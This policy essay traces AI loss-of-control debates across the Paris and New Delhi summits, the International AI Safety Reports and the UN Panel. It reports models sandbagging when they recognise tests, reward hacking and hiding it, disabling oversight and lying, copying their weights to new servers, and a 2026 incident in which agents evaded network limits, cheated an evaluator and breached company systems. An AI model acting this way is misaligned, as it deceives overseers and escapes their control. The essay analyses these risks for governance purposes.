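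Two other documents from the summit come a little closer to the subject. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries lose sight of safety, but they did not mention loss of control. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that some countries also considered a statement on human oversight in warfare. Such oversight is a separate issue from loss of control, since a weapon that fires without human approval can still be under its owner's control.

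Fifty-eight countries signed the main statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories included 24 of the 30 countries that had nominated experts for the Report, among them China, India and France. The six that did not sign were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the US. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found it hard to work out what the government disagreed with. The spokesperson did not say whether the "harder questions"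 included loss of control.

The US declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The text does not mention the Report, and neither country gave the Report as a reason for refusing to sign.

### Should declarations name loss of control?

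Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, a minister, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs". Bengio argues that the problem is urgent. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, an AFP story about his presentation in Paris, reports that he called for heavier international regulation and more safety research, and said he didn't know how we would get through this without government intervention. If the necessary work takes years, a declaration is an easy way to get officials started on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that people working on AI safety had expected Paris to respect the process begun at Bletchley, even if priorities shifted.

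But he did not want the next summit, in India, to return to Bletchley's goals. In the RUSI commentary he argues that combining extreme risks with economic growth, inclusion and present harms would increase tensions between the people who care about each, and would produce watered-down texts. He would rather give safety and security their own channels, with a narrower focus that the US might accept. His position is therefore compatible with taking loss of control very seriously while opposing its inclusion in a broad declaration. However, a narrow channel would probably include fewer countries, and those left out would face the same risk.

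Some people doubt that there is enough evidence about loss of control to support a declaration on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence can't be meaningfully estimated, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. Casper and colleagues quote the passage. Kapoor worked on the 2025 Report as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their argument is a good one against precise percentages but weaker against naming a risk, since governments prepare for many things that have never happened.

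Vance's concern was harm to innovation. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. But the Paris statement was non-binding, so naming loss of control in it would not have directly cost any company anything. The worry must be that such language would later become rules.

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if AI safety covers only future catastrophes, research on present harms loses priority and the experts on those harms lose their place in political discussions. This is a reason to name other risks too, rather than to leave out loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the distraction happens, and notes that many people who worry about existential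 risk also consider present risks. The Paris summit is a small piece of evidence against the objection. The organisers dropped existential risk from the agenda, but by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too. If existential risk had been crowding out current harms, we might have expected more discussion of them in Paris.

Both sides can find support in the *International AI Safety Report*. Those who want to name loss of control can cite the severity of the outcomes some experts fear and the argument for preparing in advance, but the report is not evidence that most experts expect loss of control.

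Their opponents can cite the consensus that the AI systems of late 2024 were not capable enough to cause loss of control. They cannot use the Report to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, because it did not rule it out for later systems. The Report also does not support Vance's argument about innovation, because it did not assess AI's benefits comprehensively or discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of AI development.

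### Criticism of the Report

Ireland's nominee had found the tone of the Interim Report too negative. The 2025 Report is somewhat gentler and states early on that AI helps people and organisations most of the time. At the presentation in Paris, however, Bengio, the Report's chair, said he was most scared by the possibility that humanity could disappear within ten years. Free Malaysia Today wrote in a caption that the Report pushed for tighter regulation, although the Report recommends no policies. People who followed only the news could easily have thought that 96 experts shared Bengio's fears. That is a fair criticism of how he launched the Report, but less so of its text.

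By contrast, Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* said that the 96 experts refrained from definitive conclusions about every risk they assessed and asked for more monitoring and evidence. This slightly overstates their caution, because they called several harms well established, including scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. It is accurate for loss of control, and a minister who wanted to do nothing could cite that uncertainty as a reason. In the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Bengio had described the aim more modestly, as a "common basis" for policymakers to understand AI's capabilities, risks and possible mitigations. Experts who disagree can provide that more easily than they can reach a verdict.

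The most detailed critique, published a week after the report, was Dobbe (2025), *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which argues that Bengio's team looked for safety in technical components rather than in the whole system. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. On this view, a component's reliability doesn't determine whether it is safe. Accurate facial recognition is dangerous when someone uses it to persecute a group, while AI weather forecasts can be safe for pilots to use despite occasional errors, because pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

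Dobbe therefore criticizes the report for defining an AI "system" without its users, concentrating on technical fixes, and not explaining how it chose which risks to include. He also objects that it describes malfunctions as causing "unintended" harm, with the focus on what users intend. Once a developer can foresee a malfunction, he argues, whoever builds or deploys the system is responsible for preventing the harm. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler tools would be better for many safety-critical settings.

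The *International AI Safety Report* has sections on bias, jobs, market concentration, the environment and privacy, so Dobbe's criticism would be weak as a complaint about missing topics. The report also has a passage on system safety, which Dobbe welcomes while noting its absence from the executive summary. His argument about power and responsibility is stronger, because a government can't tell from a list of technical methods whom to hold to account. His approach also suits passive loss of control, where an organisation stops supervising its AI. It is less clear how the approach would deal with a system that copies itself to computers outside the organisation, beyond the reach of its protocols and trained staff.

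Bengio has mostly responded to people who think the whole subject is fanciful. In an interview with GZERO, he attributed this view to "mental blocks" about things that are outside our here and now and sound like science fiction. This may explain why people dismiss the risk, but it is not evidence that they are wrong to. In July 2026 he told UN News (2026) that he wanted more governments to understand the scenarios for AI's future, and that they lacked the right tools to govern it, nationally or internationally. The report leaves open which scenario is most likely, but governments can plan for several without agreeing on that first, and this is probably the best use they could make of it.

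## The 2026 report, the New Delhi summit and the UN panel

Within a year of the 2025 Report, Bengio's team published two short supplements to it, called Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and the risks they brought, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview with the chair, quotes the October update's explanation that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report".

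The second full edition followed in early February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their statements about current AI systems describe those of late 2025. OpenAI, which had not reviewed the 2025 edition, reviewed this one, as did Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No Chinese developer did, although Zhipu had reviewed the previous edition. The informal reviewers included Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the 2025 Report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised the Paris summit.

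### Emerging risks and forecasts

The new edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, all of which the 2025 Report discussed. Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma is worst where the science is least developed, and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, can assess the broader effects of AI. Loss of control is now one of only eight risks with its own section.

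This partly answers Dobbe's complaint that the team had never explained how it chose its risks. But Ireland's nominee had asked in 2024 for more on human rights and democracy, and the team instead covered them less. A government that worries mainly about discrimination now has less reason to read the report.

The earlier editions described future progress as slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The 2026 Report adds forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also reports that in late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

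At that rate, getting from half an hour to an eight-hour working day would take four doublings, or 28 months, until the spring of 2028. By July 2026, according to UN News, the UN Panel already expected agents to "soon" handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The two statements may not use the same standard of reliability, but anyone who planned around the trend probably underestimated the pace of progress.

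The section on loss of control contains no forecast of loss of control itself, and it lists the lack of such forecasts as a gap in the evidence.

### Capabilities, propensity and environment

The 2026 Report names three factors that would have to be present for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The first two factors come from the 2025 Report, which touched on the third only by remarking that the danger depends on what people connect a system to. The 2026 Report discusses the third factor separately.

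An AI system is more dangerous in a critical environment, such as a power grid or financial system. The danger also depends on what the system can access and what it has permission to do, such as run code or move money. A system with access to cloud computing might copy itself there, whereas a customer service chatbot lacks that access.

Governments can influence the environment more directly than the other factors. Suppose two experts both see a 50% chance that sufficiently capable systems will arrive, and a 20% chance that such a system would then turn its abilities against people. The first expects companies to give these systems wide access, and puts the chance that one gets the opportunity to do so at 50%. The second expects strict limits and puts it at 4%. Their overall estimates are 5% and 0.4%, although they agree about the technology. A rule limiting access could lower the risk from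 the first estimate towards the second, even if the scientific dispute remained unsettled.

Multiplying the factors has a weakness because they aren't independent. A capable system may be able to widen its own access, which is why the section refers to access that systems "have or can gain".

### Models that recognise tests

The most important new evidence is about how models behave when tested. In some experiments, leading models had begun to distinguish reliably between an evaluation and real use. In one evaluation, researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous subjects and told it that they might remove some of its knowledge if it scored highly. The model's written reasoning covered first whether this was a test of alignment and then whether to do badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would restrict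 their deployment.

Some of these tests were easy to recognise. Another test gave o3 a checklist of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete, and its reasoning included the remark that they "do not make sense". Better-designed tests might therefore go unrecognised for longer, but research on preventing test recognition had barely started.

Models had also become better at gaming their tests, which researchers call "reward hacking". Penalising this can lead some models to hide it instead of stopping.

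Other abilities were less advanced. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. But agents still failed on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control, which would require a system to combine several such abilities over long periods in the real world.

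In all three editions, the main reassurance about loss of control was that AI systems weren't capable enough to cause it. That judgment depends partly on tests, which had become less trustworthy by 2026. The new evidence is therefore more a reason to have less confidence in measurements of how far models were from escaping human control than a sign that they were close to it.

The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament, quotes a similar finding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute reported in December 2025 that models were improving in some of the capabilities they would need to evade human control. The two findings are only partly independent, because the institute also supplies some of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat.

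### Why experts disagree, and what changed between editions

Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to differing views on what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Experts who find loss of control implausible argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Models that recognise tests are a problem for the second argument but not for the first.

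The 2026 Report is more informative about the dispute over loss of control than the 2025 Report, which mostly linked it to the speed of progress. But it still doesn't give figures for how many experts hold each view.

| | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report (January 2025) | 2026 Report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
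| **State of capabilities** | Too limited to pose a significant risk | Rudimentary versions of several relevant abilities; no meaningful risk of active loss of control | Early signs, including recognition of tests; not enough for loss of control |
| **Range of expert opinion** | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention | The same three views | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention given the severity |

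Only the middle row reflects new evidence. No discovery prompted the change in definition, and the executive summary of the 2026 Report still uses the January 2025 wording. If a rogue system had spread so widely that removing it meant shutting down half the world's data centres, there would be a clear path to regaining control, but it would be extremely costly. The new definition includes that case, while the old one arguably doesn't.

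The reduction from three expert views to two is also a matter of wording. Nothing in the section suggests that anyone who thought loss of control was likely has changed their mind. The section now groups them with people who think it unlikely but serious, so a minister can no longer see that the more alarmed group exists. Similarly, the table of relevant capabilities has seven entries instead of ten, and "oversight evasion" replaces "scheming", but the text still treats hacking and automated AI research as relevant.

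Passive loss of control now gets only a footnote, which refers readers to the section on human autonomy for partly similar scenarios.

### The missing American nominee

The page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website lists 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. That is one nation fewer than in 2025, because the United States left. The other five governments that had nominated experts but refused to sign the Paris statement, including the United Kingdom, stayed.

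Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but had declined to sign the final one. He added that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce, which appeared in the 2025 report, did not answer a request for comment, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to something in the text or were just withdrawing from international projects. In January 2026 the US had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

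The decision made little difference to the science, since researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write the report and the leading American companies still reviewed it. It mattered more for the purpose Sunak gave the project in 2023, which was to build a common understanding among the countries that would negotiate over AI. The government with authority over most of the leading developers no longer backed the report.

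### New Delhi, February 2026

Before India's AI Impact Summit opened, Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties but hoped for informal coordination. The summit's declaration is dated 19 February but came out two days later. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, while Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later put the total at 91. The endorsers included the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom.

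*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the full text of the declaration, which does not mention the International AI Safety Report, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest it comes is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Most of the declaration is about access to computing power, skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science.

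A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the same as the final text, so last-minute bargaining can't explain why the declaration omits risk.

The US and UK refused to sign the Paris statement, which mentioned safety, but both signed the New Delhi declaration, which said less about it. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the UN and promises to respect "national sovereignty". This probably mattered more to American officials than the omission of loss of control, since they had reportedly disliked the multilateralism of the Paris text, which also said little about severe risks. Fortune (2026) found the summit week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped for a real change in how the world governs AI.

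In India's foreword to the 2026 Report, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities", called global frameworks for managing risk "immature", and pointed to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He also tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Less than three weeks later, he announced a declaration that kept the points about inclusion and access but dropped those about security, risk frameworks and capability thresholds. Unlike a minister's foreword, a declaration needs the agreement of dozens of governments.

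### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and Bengio's team on the International AI Safety Report follows a similar rule. The Panel's remit is far broader than that team's, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, from economics to child safety. The Panel also describes the evidence dilemma, though not by that name, warning that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

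In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief of 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described incidents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. AI agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had tried to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. The brief used disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

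*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the brief's definition of loss of control, which is that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Unlike the 2026 Report's definition, it doesn't require that regaining control be costly or impossible, which brings it closer to the EU's Code of Practice. The summer's agents arguably met the brief's definition for a while, but they did not meet the 2026 Report's, because people stopped them.

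Bengio said in the release that researchers had long warned of three conditions, which match the three factors of the 2026 Report: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and runs in a setting that lets it do so. He said that over the summer all three had "came together in a real system" rather than in a laboratory. If he is right, the three conditions aren't enough for loss of control in the severe sense, because people could still end the incident. The conditions come in degrees, and these agents were capable enough to break into a company's systems but not to keep people from shutting them out.

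The UN Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, or the end of this incident as proof that people could stop a more capable agent. Both refusals seem right. The press release is less restrained. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one company's failures, even alongside wider research.

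The release also offers a more ordinary lesson, that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this should have been the main lesson. In their view, the system did what its builders had set it up to do, and harmful shortcuts become "the logical route" if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They object that the Panel chose an incident with AI agents as its first subject, and they object to treating the agents' written reasoning as though a mind had produced it. They would hold the company liable instead of looking for technical fixes.

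They are right that "misalignment" can hide the people who made the decisions. The brief says that civil liability raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover, but these are reasons to work out the law rather than neglect it. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because Bengio's teams use "misalignment" for the behaviour itself, whatever caused it. If harmful shortcuts are the logical route for an agent in a badly designed environment, agents at other companies will take them too. Liability gives firms a reason to prevent this, but it works less well for irreversible disasters.

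### Bengio's several roles

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. The full text is published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and named loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. He said that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. He also said that governments should license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and that international agreements should guarantee all these measures. Like Tucker and colleagues, he supports making companies pay for the harm they cause.

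The Report and the UN Panel make no recommendations, and neither is the source of these demands or of his forecasts. At a meeting in New York that week, he said it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). The brief gives no such probability.

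Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and campaigns for particular laws. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Governments that find the same three conditions in the February report and the September brief may think that two groups of scientists reached them separately. Another problem is that Bengio has the final say on the Report's content and also has research interests of his own. Among the possible remedies for misalignment, the 2026 Report describes AI that predicts without acting as an agent, which is the approach of LawZero, the non-profit he founded.

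Bengio tries to keep the roles apart. Transformer notes that he gave some answers as a researcher and not as chair. The texts are also more cautious than he is, and if he were bending them to his opinions, we would expect them to share his forecasts. More than 100 experts contributed to the Report, and Ressa and 38 other members share responsibility for the Panel's work. His influence is easier to suspect in the choice of subjects, because the Panel covers seven domains and its first brief was about the risk that worries him most. The incident had just happened, which is a good enough reason for that choice, but a different chair for one of the two bodies would remove the suspicion.

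### Towards Geneva

The US has also limited its involvement in the UN's work. Brookings (2026) reports that it took part only at working level when the Panel presented its findings in Geneva in July 2026. At the same meeting, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced that the next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to include developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science. Speaking on behalf of about forty countries, Rösti named three threats: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

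In August the Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans for the Geneva summit, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, argues in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that few summits change the course of events but that this one has to.

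Bengio's team has published each edition shortly before a summit. On that pattern, a third edition would be due by the spring of 2027, and the team would again have to decide what to leave to the UN Panel. In February 2026 it seemed clear that the Report would cover emerging risks and the Panel the broader effects of AI, but the Panel's first brief, seven months later, also dealt with emerging risks. The Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and could respond to an incident within two months, while the Report still depends on a secretariat shared by the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal.
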